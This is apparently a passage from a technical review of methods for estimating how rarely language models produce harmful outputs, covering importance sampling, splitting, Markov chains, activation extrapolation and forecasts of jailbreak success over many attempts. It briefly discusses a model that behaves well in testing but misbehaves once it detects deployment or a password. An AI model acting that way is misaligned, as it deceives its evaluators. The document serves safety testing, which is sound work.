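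Judge errors can be especially disruptive with importance sampling. In the first example, the proposal refuses 80% of the time and the original model almost always does, so a typical refusal has a weight of 1.25. Wrongly flagging one refusal among 500 samples therefore adds 0.25 percentage points to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate. The average effect of such errors is the same as in naive sampling, but here a single mistake can add more to the estimate than a hundred real hits combined. People should read the flagged replies with the largest weights first, because each is either a judge error or a harmful reply that the proposal produces too rarely.

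Steering requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models don't have. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals could work for testers who can only supply the start of a reply and read the model's token probabilities.

They also tested the method only on single questions to models that answer without a reasoning stage, but they give formulas for extending it. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge sees only the final answer. For a conversation with a simulated user, the weight is the product of the weights for all the model's turns. Both extensions multiply more terms together, so the weights are likely to vary more.

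### Training a proposal without any hits

Angell and colleagues' selection step needs some harmful replies to learn from. If the behaviour occurs once in 100 million samples, even a moderately steered model may never produce it. Yang and colleagues' method trains the proposal without examples of the behaviour.

Their proposal model is the original model with a small trainable change to its weights. Training uses a surrogate, a score that indicates how close the model is to the behaviour and changes smoothly with the weights. In their simplest test, the behaviour is producing a particular token (a word or word fragment) anywhere in the output. The surrogate is the log-probability that the proposal model gives this token, averaged across all steps. It provides a direction for training even if the token never appears.

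Training on the surrogate alone would teach the proposal to produce the token in a few easy ways, leaving other ways of producing it with very large weights. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities. In each round, they draw 128 outputs from the current proposal and calculate the effective sample size, then strengthen the penalty if it is below a target or relax it if it is above. They calculate it from all the outputs until at least 10% of the batch are hits, and from only the hits after that. After 300 rounds, they stop changing the proposal and estimate the probability from fresh samples.

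Yang and colleagues warn that a proposal can have a high effective sample size and still miss some routes to the behaviour. The penalty can't recover routes that the surrogate leaves out. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, they suggest a surrogate that rewards any delete command. This wastes some samples on harmless attempts, but it is safer than rewarding only one way of causing the damage.

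### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In 246 of them, the model had to produce a given token within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The rarest event had a probability of about one in a billion.

They could check these probabilities because of a shortcut that works for tokens. Suppose the model is about to choose its next token and gives the target a probability of one in a billion. The tester can add that number to a running total without waiting for the target to appear. For a target token $v$, one ordinary sample gives the estimate

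$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} P(v \mid y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not yet appeared}].$$

Every sample contributes to the estimate, so about a million samples were enough to measure even the rarest token events to within about 1%. Counting hits would have taken about 100 billion samples to get within 10%.

For GPT-2 token events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method used on average less than 1/800 of the computing time of naive sampling, even counting the time to train the proposal. This average is a geometric mean over ten events at each output length, and the saving held at every accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted. At 50 tokens, the method needed about 37 minutes on one processor to give an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of runs, compared with about 25 days for naive sampling.

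With 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude for the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$. In a typical case, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For an event with a probability of one in 100 million, that range runs from about one in 1.5 billion to one in 7 million. This is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event, but not to show that a new model is twice as risky as the old one.

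This error is also larger than expected from the effective sample size. The training target for the effective sample size among hits was 10% of the maximum, which corresponds to $V = 9$. If 30% of samples are hits, the variance formula gives a relative standard error of about 50% for 128 samples, so most estimates should be within a factor of two or three of the true value. Some proposals may have missed the training target, but undetected modes would also produce an error larger than expected.

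Events that needed three particular words were harder to estimate. The table shows four of them for GPT-2 with outputs of ten tokens. The sample counts are how many samples were needed to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, and the last column includes training.

| Words required | True probability | Naive samples | Proposal samples | Naive computing time ÷ total for the method |
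|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in order | 0.010% | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| "a", "the", "king", in order | 0.0030% | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 0.00037% | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

At a probability of 0.01%, naive sampling took less than half as much computing time as importance sampling, because training a proposal for one event takes far more computation than drawing a few tens of thousands of short samples. Importance sampling would compare better if one proposal served many prompts, as in Angell and colleagues' tests, or if the tester needed a more precise estimate.

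### How far the events are from real harms

The token events differ greatly from the harms that safety testers care about. GPT-2 continued the opening "Once upon a time", and Gemma-2 was asked for a story. Many of the rarest targets were fragments of computer code or odd strings such as "ThumbnailImage". A program can detect these targets with certainty, so the tests involve no judge errors. A harmful answer can take many forms, usually runs to hundreds of tokens, and has no single token whose probability could serve as a surrogate.

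The test closest to a real harm used a simple classifier that scored text for profanity by adding up a value for each word. Its events were much more common. The rarest had a probability of about 0.006%, and the reference estimate for it had a relative standard error of 18%. The test therefore provides no evidence about profane outputs at a rate of one in a million, let alone about dangerous instructions.

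Two other results suggest that performance would be worse on realistic events. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for comparable single-token events. Yang and colleagues also took a proposal trained for one word and reused it on events that allowed other words or required extra ones. The error grew with the mismatch, and some mismatch is almost inevitable for a real harm.

Yang and colleagues trained a steered proposal with their own surrogate and penalty, rather than testing Angell and colleagues' method directly. On 50-token outputs, the steered proposal lost more of its advantage than the weight-based proposal as the required accuracy increased. This suggests that a more flexible proposal can cover more of the ways an event can occur, although the comparison involved only token and profanity events.

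### Rounding errors in the weights

Importance sampling is much more sensitive to numerical nondeterminism than counting. Counting unsafe replies requires only the text of each reply, but an importance weight is a ratio of probabilities, so it also depends on the exact probability of every token. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), which applies importance sampling to financial losses, lists exact evaluation of this ratio among the conditions for an unbiased estimate. For language models, that condition can fail when one program generates the text and another computes its probability, or when the same program computes it in a different batch.

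Suppose each token's log-probability differs between sampling and scoring by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. This is an assumed figure, well below the 0.0625 by which rounding to BF16 can move a single score. Independent errors add up in proportion to the square root of the length, so for a 500-token reply the logarithm of the weight is off by about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 0.22.$$

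A typical weight is then wrong by about 25%, which matters little after averaging over many hits. If the errors in the logarithm of the weight are normally distributed around zero, they raise the average estimate by about 2.5%, and in the example with equal weights they increase the relative standard error only from 8.9% to 9.2%. For 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the logarithm is off by about 1, which raises the average estimate by 65%.

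If the errors in the tokens' log-probabilities all have the same sign, the total error grows in proportion to the reply's length. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 after 500 tokens, which changes the weight by a factor of about 150. A mismatch in settings could easily cause such an error. Suppose the proposal samples with top-p truncation, which removes 1% of the probability at an average step, but the scoring program ignores truncation. Each sampled token was then about 1% more likely than the program assumes, so the weights of 500-token replies come out about 150 times too large if the original model's probabilities are correct.

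A tester can avoid these errors by saving the proposal's token probabilities during generation, after applying temperature and truncation, instead of recalculating them later. If the proposal switches back to the original model after ten tokens, the program should set all later ratios to exactly 1. With random errors of 0.01 per token, this reduces the error in the logarithm of the importance weight from 0.22 to about 0.03.

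To measure the remaining error, the tester can use the original model as its own proposal and run the replies through the same sampling and scoring programs. Every weight should then be exactly 1. Scatter in the log weights around zero indicates random error, while an average that moves away from zero as replies get longer indicates systematic error.

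## Markov chains, splitting and other routes to rare outputs

Importance sampling needs a second model that misbehaves more often, and the tester has to know the probability of every token under both models. Multilevel splitting uses only the original model and breaks a very unlikely event into several steps, each only moderately unlikely.

### Six steps of one in ten

Suppose every output has a score and the behaviour of interest starts at level 6. One output in ten reaches level 1, one in ten of those reaches level 2, and so on. The probability of reaching level 6 is then

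$$p = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}.$$

The tester draws 1,000 outputs, of which about 100 reach level 1. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, changes each copy at random without letting it fall below level 1, and counts how many reach level 2. After six rounds, the tester estimates $p$ by multiplying together the share of outputs that reached the next level in each round.

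A share of $q$ among $n$ independent samples has a relative variance of $(1-q)/(qn)$, and the relative variances of the six rounds approximately add up. The relative standard error is therefore about

$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 23\%.$$

This takes 6,000 samples. Naive sampling would produce 0.006 hits on average from the same number, and would need about 18.5 million samples to be equally precise. Larger steps increase the error to 39% with three steps of 1% and 2,000 samples each, and to 82% with two steps of 0.1% and 3,000 samples each.

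The 23% error is too low because copies of the same survivor resemble each other until random changes have made them nearly independent. If the 1,000 outputs in each round after the first give only as much information as 200 independent ones, the error rises to about 48%.

### A score that rises on the way to the event

Splitting works only if the score rises in steps on the way to the event. A binary harmfulness label gives every refusal 0 and every harmful reply 1, so the first step up is already the one-in-a-million event. A judge with five grades helps only if the middle grades are common enough. If almost every reply is a refusal that scores 0, reaching 0.25 may be nearly as rare as reaching 1.

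The ideal score for a partial output is the probability that it ends in a hit. But Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, this score is the probability the tester wants to estimate. Calculating it exactly means summing over all possible continuations, and GPT-2 has about $10^{47}$ of them for an output of only ten tokens. Training another model to predict the score doesn't avoid the problem, because a one-in-a-million behaviour gives only about one positive example per million samples.

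A tester therefore has to use a substitute, such as the number of words in a reply that suggest it is unsafe. Like the surrogate for a trained proposal, the substitute can leave out part of the behaviour. A word count, for example, misses any harmful reply that contains none of the chosen words.

Splitting is easier to apply to image classifiers because they produce suitable scores. According to Yang and colleagues, Webb and colleagues used it in 2019 to estimate how often a classifier would cross a safety threshold.

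### Rewriting part of an output

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method that physicists use to simulate rare changes in molecules. It produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output depends only on the one before it:

1. Draw an output from the model and score it.
2. Choose a random position, keep the text before it and let the model rewrite the rest.
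3. If the score has not fallen, accept the new output. If it has fallen, accept it with a probability that depends on the size of the drop, and otherwise count the old output again.
4. Return to step 2.

Let $\phi(y)$ be the score of output $y$, and let $\lambda$ set how strongly the chain favours high scores. The chance of accepting a new output $y'$ is

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\lambda[\phi(y')-\phi(y)]}\right).$$

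With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chain accepts a drop of four points 14% of the time. Over many steps, it visits outputs in proportion to a tilted version of the model's own probabilities:

$$P_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{\lambda\phi(y)}P(y)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

Here $Z(\lambda)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one output scores ten points higher than another, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ makes its probability relative to the other's about 150 times what it was under the original model.

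The acceptance rule doesn't include $P(y)$ because the model writes the new ending, so its probabilities cancel. This rule applies when all outputs have the same length. If lengths vary, the tester must also multiply the exponential by the old length divided by the new one, because a longer output has more places to cut.

The tester still has to convert what the chain visits into a probability, and $Z(\lambda)$ is unknown. The solution is to run chains at several tilts and use the overlap between them. Suppose ordinary samples have scores of 0 to 8 and a tilted chain has scores of 5 to 15. Both cover the range from 5 to 8, so comparing their counts there gives the constant for the tilted chain, which then extends the estimate up to 15. Dorman and colleagues use a method from computational chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, to do this for all the tilts together. It gives each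 output in the pooled set a weight of

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\lambda_j\phi(y)}/Z(\lambda_j)},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of the pooled outputs that came from tilt $\lambda_j$. The average of $w(y)h(y)$ over the pool estimates the probability of a hit, with $h(y)$ equal to 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise.

Neither formula uses the model's weights or token probabilities, so Dorman and colleagues say that outside researchers could apply the method through a standard API. The API would have to let them write the start of a reply for the model to continue.

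### Children's stories that are hard to read

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. It continued one fixed story opening for 100 tokens at temperature 1. They used two scores. One was the log-probability of the output, and the other was the automated readability index:

$$4.71 \times \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

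Text with words of four letters and sentences of ten words scores about 2, and a score of 14 corresponds to university-level reading. A high score is therefore a harmless example of unwanted behaviour in a model that writes for children.

For each score, Dorman and colleagues combined about 8 million outputs from the chains with 200,000 ordinary samples. They compared the results with those from 4.2 million ordinary samples, which took about the same number of generated tokens. Ordinary sampling produced no outputs in many of the extreme score ranges. The chains reached those ranges, gave much narrower intervals relative to the estimates, and produced estimates orders of magnitude below what ordinary sampling could detect.

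The accuracy of those lowest estimates is uncertain. A one-in-a-million output appears only about four times in 4.2 million ordinary samples, so counting can't check estimates for anything much rarer. Dorman and colleagues compared the estimates from the full chains with those from their first halves. In some of the extreme ranges, the estimate changed by almost its own size, and they conclude only that it is probably of the right order of magnitude. They also tried the same tilts on four other story openings, where the chains reached further than ordinary sampling in all but one of the extremes.

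Some of the highest readability scores came from nonsense, such as a made-up name that repeats one syllable dozens of times. Strongly tilted chains often got stuck in such text because almost any change lowered the score. The nonsense counts as a hit here because it is hard to read. But if the score counted alarming words, the chain could produce lists of those words that a judge would consider harmless.

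The chain's method of rewriting text also handles refusals poorly. The published algorithm always keeps the first generated token, so a chain that starts with the first word of a refusal can never change it. A tester could easily let the chain cut before that token, but Dorman and colleagues explain that changes near the beginning would still be unlikely, because few random cuts fall there and rewriting nearly the whole output usually gives a typical one with a lower score, which the chain rejects. If the opening decides whether a model complies, the chain will rarely move from a refusal to a compliant answer.

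Dorman and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to let chains at different tilts swap outputs. Another is to generate the new endings under a jailbreak prompt, but the tester would then need the token probabilities after all.

Repeating the method for many prompts also takes a lot of compute. Running it for one prompt and one score took about 400 million tokens, so the 313 harmful requests in Angell and colleagues' tests would take about 125 billion at the same rate.

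### No hits below one in 100,000

Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' method on five of their single-token events for GPT-2 Small, using ten-token outputs. The score was their usual surrogate, the target's average log-probability. Each estimate used 128,000 outputs, including about 6,000 ordinary samples.

| True probability | Hits expected from 128,000 ordinary samples | Share of hits with the method | Estimate |
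|---|---|---|---|
| $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79 | 0.10% | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.5 | 0.0067% | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The method was fairly accurate for the two most common events but found no hits for the others, even though its computing budget was, by Yang and colleagues' accounting, 1.38 times that of their own method. Their method made all five targets common.

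Yang and colleagues, who developed the competing method, ran Dorman and colleagues' method with ten fixed tilts not tuned for each event. These tilts were weak, raising the hit rate by a factor of only 1.7 for the most common event and 5.8 for the next. Even a sixfold increase would give only about 1.4 expected hits for the event at $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, so it is unsurprising that they found none. The test shows that the method can fail with an untuned schedule, but not how well it would work with a well-tuned one.

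Yang and colleagues also warn that chains can pass the standard convergence check without finding any hits. The check compares chains with one another, and chains that all miss the same event can still agree.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton use greedy decoding and estimate how often a random input makes a given rare token the model's top choice. Each input either produces the token or doesn't, so $p(x)$ is always 0 or 1 and the estimate is of a behaviour rate over inputs.

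The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and Spanish words. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently except for a few fixed ones. For each model and kind of input, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The reference probabilities for the rarest targets are rough, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Each method then had about 65,000 model calls, too few for naive sampling to find most of the targets even once.

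Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling changes how often each token appears at each position. It uses gradients to approximate how much a token at position $i$ raises the target's logit. If $s_i(x_i)$ is the average effect of token $x_i$ and $p_i$ its original probability, the new probability is

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{\lambda s_i(x_i)}.$$

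This treats the positions separately, so it can miss combinations. If the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens match, no single token has a large effect.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling handles combinations of tokens by running a Markov chain over whole inputs. At each step it uses the gradient to propose a new token at one random position, then accepts or rejects the change. The chain visits inputs more often if they give the target a high logit, much as Dorman and colleagues' chain more often visits high-scoring outputs.

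### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's other two methods run ordinary random inputs, record the model's internal activations or final logits, and extrapolate to rarer values. They don't need to find an input that produces the target.

The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, treats the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit as normally distributed. If the target is on average 12 points behind, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap has to be six standard deviations smaller than average for the target to come first. That happens about once in a billion inputs. The estimate depends entirely on the gap staying normally distributed far beyond the observed data. In practice, Wu and Hilton adjusted the formula to fit the known probabilities.

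Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the model's final activations, the numbers it uses to calculate the logits, into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines each observed value of one with every observed value of the other. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Suppose the target comes first only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large enough on one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, both are large enough on one input in a million, so 65,536 real samples will probably contain no hits. But about 66 of those samples have a large first part and about 66 have a large second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial samples with roughly 4,300 hits, which matches the true rate of one in a million.

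Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other at extreme values. If the second part is large ten times as often when the first is large as it is overall, the true rate is ten times an estimate that assumes independence, and more samples won't correct the error. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of the importance-sampling methods. They attribute the plateau to the independence assumption.

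The table shows typical errors as factors, calculated from the root-mean-square error that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 5 means an estimate is typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
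| Independent Token Gradient | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did better overall. The independent-token method led on the smallest model, and the Markov chain led on the largest. The ranking also depended on the inputs. For Spanish text on the four-layer model, Quadratic Logit Decomposition was more accurate than the Markov chain.

These errors are probably smaller than those a tester would get in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other target tokens with known probabilities. Someone measuring an unknown risk would have no known probabilities to fit such a curve to.

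Extrapolation is still of interest because importance sampling can't work in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of $2^{-256}$ for that choice.

The safety concern is that a model might behave well in testing but misbehave when it sees signs that it has been deployed. Testers might be unable to produce a convincing sign, so a search would find no bad behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a very broad distribution that includes every possible deployment input, even if only with a tiny probability. Their experiments don't show that extrapolation would detect such a model. If it misbehaved only when given one exact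 password, its activations on ordinary inputs might contain no evidence of this.

The behaviours in these tests were also single tokens, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton note that the definition can cover more realistic behaviour if another model acts as judge, for example by answering whether code contains bugs, but they did not test this. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2026 workshop paper by Cao and colleagues made importance sampling over inputs more computationally efficient.

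### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, generates many outputs in parallel and estimates how promising each one is while it is still incomplete. It copies the promising ones, drops others and tracks the weights needed to correct for this selection. The method resembles splitting, except that the stages are positions in the text and a learned "twist" function scores the partial outputs.

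Yang and colleagues note that training the twist function for a yes-or-no behaviour requires examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get when it is rare. They tried a variant that looked two tokens ahead instead of using a learned function. On ten token events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling. Repeated copying left too few distinct openings. This result is only weak evidence about how the original method would perform with a well-trained twist function.

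### Comparing the methods

The table includes the importance-sampling methods that use a less safe model. "Lowest probability checked" means the lowest probability for which a separate reference value was available and the method gave an estimate above zero.

| Method | Access needed | Positive examples needed to start | Lowest probability checked | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Yes | 1 in 10,000 | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters |
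| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | No, but needs a surrogate score | About 1 in a billion | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion parameters |
| Markov chain over outputs (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to continue a partial reply | No, but needs a graded score | About 1 in 100,000, in Yang and colleagues' test | GPT-2 Small, 120 million parameters |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Weights | No, but the search must find some | About 1 in a billion | Four-layer transformer |
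| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Weights and activations | No | About 1 in a billion | Four-layer transformer |

Only Angell and colleagues' steered proposal has been checked on harmful replies, against reference probabilities no lower than one in 10,000. The checks at one in a billion all used single tokens. A tester with access to the weights could start with the steered proposal if it produces some harmful replies, and otherwise train a proposal with a surrogate. An outside tester who can only continue partial replies can use only the Markov chain, and would first have to find a score that rises gradually from refusal to harm.

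## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

A user who gets a refusal can simply ask again. A tester may therefore want to know what share of prompts would produce at least one hit in $N$ attempts each, but can afford only $n$ samples per prompt, with $n$ much smaller than $N$. One prompt produces at least one hit in $N$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p(x))^N$, and the share is the average of this over prompts:

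$$S(N) = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p(x))^N\right]$$

Papers on mathematics and coding call this quantity pass@k, and papers on jailbreaks call it the attack success rate at $N$.

### Why the average rate is not enough

Putting the behaviour rate $r$ into the formula for a single prompt gives $1-(1-r)^N$, which is correct if every attempt uses a newly drawn prompt. If the attempts repeat the same prompts, this value is too high whenever the prompts differ in risk, because a risky prompt's second and later hits don't increase the share of prompts with at least one hit.

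Suppose the per-prompt probabilities follow a Beta(0.2, 20) distribution, which here describes how prompts differ, not uncertainty about a single rate. The average probability is about 1%, but half of the prompts are below 0.1%, and about one in eight is below one in a million.

| Attempts per prompt | Share with a hit, Beta(0.2, 20) | Share with a hit, every prompt at the average |
|---|---|---|
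| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 30% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 71% | over 99.9% |

### The Beta-binomial formula

The Beta density is $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}/B(\alpha,\beta)$, where the Beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes it integrate to 1. The chance of no hits in $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, and multiplying the density by this only changes an exponent:

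$$\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^N] = \int_0^1 \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The share of prompts with at least one hit is therefore

$$S(N) = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Each factor in the product is the chance that a prompt with no hits in $j$ attempts produces none on the next one. In the example, the chance of a hit is 0.99% on the first attempt and $0.2/120.2$, or 0.17%, after 100 attempts without one. Each prompt's own risk stays the same, but the risky prompts have already produced hits by then, so the remaining ones are mostly safe.

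### Fitting the distribution from counts

The obvious way to find $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is to calculate each prompt's observed rate $k_i/n_i$ and fit a Beta distribution to those rates. This treats noisy estimates as exact, and it breaks down when a prompt has no hits, because the likelihood contains the logarithm of the rate. The Beta-binomial likelihood uses the counts directly. For $K$ prompts, the tester finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximise

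$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log B(k_i+\alpha,\;n_i-k_i+\beta) - K\log B(\alpha,\beta).$$

A computer does this in moments, and the number of samples can differ between prompts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, simulated this fit with 159 prompts, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$. Estimates from 50 samples per prompt were almost as precise as those from 1,000, whereas adding prompts kept improving precision. When the total was fixed at 10,000 samples, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten samples from each of 1,000 prompts.

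Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use the same likelihood but give more samples to prompts that have produced few hits. For a simpler estimator, they derive the best number of samples for a prompt, which is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2N-1}}$. This is largest at $p = 1/(2N)$, so for a forecast at 1,000 attempts, the most samples go to prompts with a hit probability of about one in 2,000. A prompt that the model complies with a quarter of the time needs very few samples, because it will almost certainly produce a hit within 1,000 attempts.

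### Why the growth follows a power law

If a prompt has probability $p$ of producing a hit on each attempt, its chance of no hits in $N$ attempts falls exponentially with $N$, roughly as $e^{-pN}$. The average of this chance over many prompts can fall much more slowly, because most prompts with $p$ well below $1/N$ still have no hit after $N$ attempts. Most prompts with $p$ well above $1/N$ have produced one by then, so the share without a hit depends on how many prompts have $p$ below about $1/N$.

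Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that if the density near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, the share without a hit eventually shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$. Under mild conditions the reverse is also true, so a power law in the number of attempts implies a density of this shape. For a Beta distribution $b$ equals $\alpha$, and

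$$1-S(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With $\alpha = 0.2$, halving the share without a hit takes 32 times as many attempts. With $\alpha = 1$, it takes twice as many. In one passage, Feng and colleagues describe a small $\alpha$ as meaning that risk grows rapidly and a high success rate needs few attempts, but their own formula implies the opposite.

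The theorem explained why success over repeated jailbreak attempts followed a power law for several leading models, as researchers had reported in December 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed those data, which covered 159 harmful prompts, and found the expected concentration of small success probabilities. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so there were no prompts that almost never worked to slow the growth, and the model's success rate rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty and partly because researchers are more likely to publish striking patterns.

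Many forecasters draw a straight line through the early part of the curve on logarithmic scales. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the curve are not independent, because they come from the same samples, and that they differ in precision. The early slope can also differ from the later one. Suppose 95% of prompts have hit probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the probabilities for the other 5% follow a Beta(0.1, 1) distribution, which has many values near zero. A line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.7% of prompts will have no hits after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.5%, and nearly all of those prompts come from the smaller group.

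Schaeffer and colleagues instead sort the per-prompt rates into bins and fit a distribution to them. On synthetic data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the straight-line method. Kazdan and colleagues, an overlapping group, later found that the binned fit puts too much weight near zero. They report that the Beta-binomial fit was at least as accurate as both older methods for every model, number of attempts and budget they tested, with 10,000 samples per problem as the reference.

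### From 100 samples to 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested the approach on jailbreaks, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, both at temperature 1. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with grading instructions. The attacks could reword the request on each attempt, so a request's probability of success reflects randomness in both the attack and the model.

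For every combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to get a reference value. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, predicted the share of requests with a hit after 1,000 attempts, and repeated this five times. Their preferred formula starts from the share measured at $n$ attempts and uses the fit only for the growth after that:

$$\hat S(N) = 1-\bigl(1-\hat S(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

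If 70% of requests have a hit after 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 is $1 - 0.30 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 88%.

The average absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, 86% lower than the 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 points, but the 12 listed results average 1.66. The error was 2.3 points with 50 samples per request and 1.3 with 200.

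The baseline is easy to beat because it puts each request's own observed rate into $1-(1-k_i/n)^N$. A request with no hits in 100 samples gets a predicted probability of 0 for any $N$, while one with a single hit gets $1-0.99^{1000}$, or almost exactly 1, at $N=1000$. The baseline therefore predicts almost no growth beyond the share already seen at 100 attempts, and its 12-point error mostly reflects the growth in the true share.

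The predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast. In the worst case, the method predicted 82.5% and the reference was 88.6%. Errors also look small when nearly every request succeeds. In one combination, the prediction of 96.4% was only 2.3 points below the reference, but it implied 2.7 times as many requests without a hit as there were. The choice of judge could matter more than the forecasting error. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the reference was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other.

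None of these behaviours was rare. The fitted distributions imply average hit rates of at least 3% per attempt, and the forecast covered only a tenfold increase in attempts. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 samples, or about predicting a million attempts from 100.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a Beta distribution described their counts. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The marginal one also had the 6-point prediction error. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to too many requests with observed rates near 0 or 1.

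### Requests that never produce a hit

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, raise a stronger objection in their statistical supplement. They took 100 samples for each of 100 harmful requests on three models with a safety defence, and most requests to two of the models never produced a hit. A Beta distribution gives no probability to exactly zero, so it implies that every request will eventually succeed. They therefore added a point mass at zero, meaning that a share $\pi$ of requests can never succeed:

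$$S(N) = (1-\pi)\left[1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right]$$

Feng and colleagues give a similar extension in an appendix, for requests that a filter or a firm refusal always blocks. With this extension, the share levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of approaching 100%.

Even this version fitted badly.

| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted at 100 | Fitted at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
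| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

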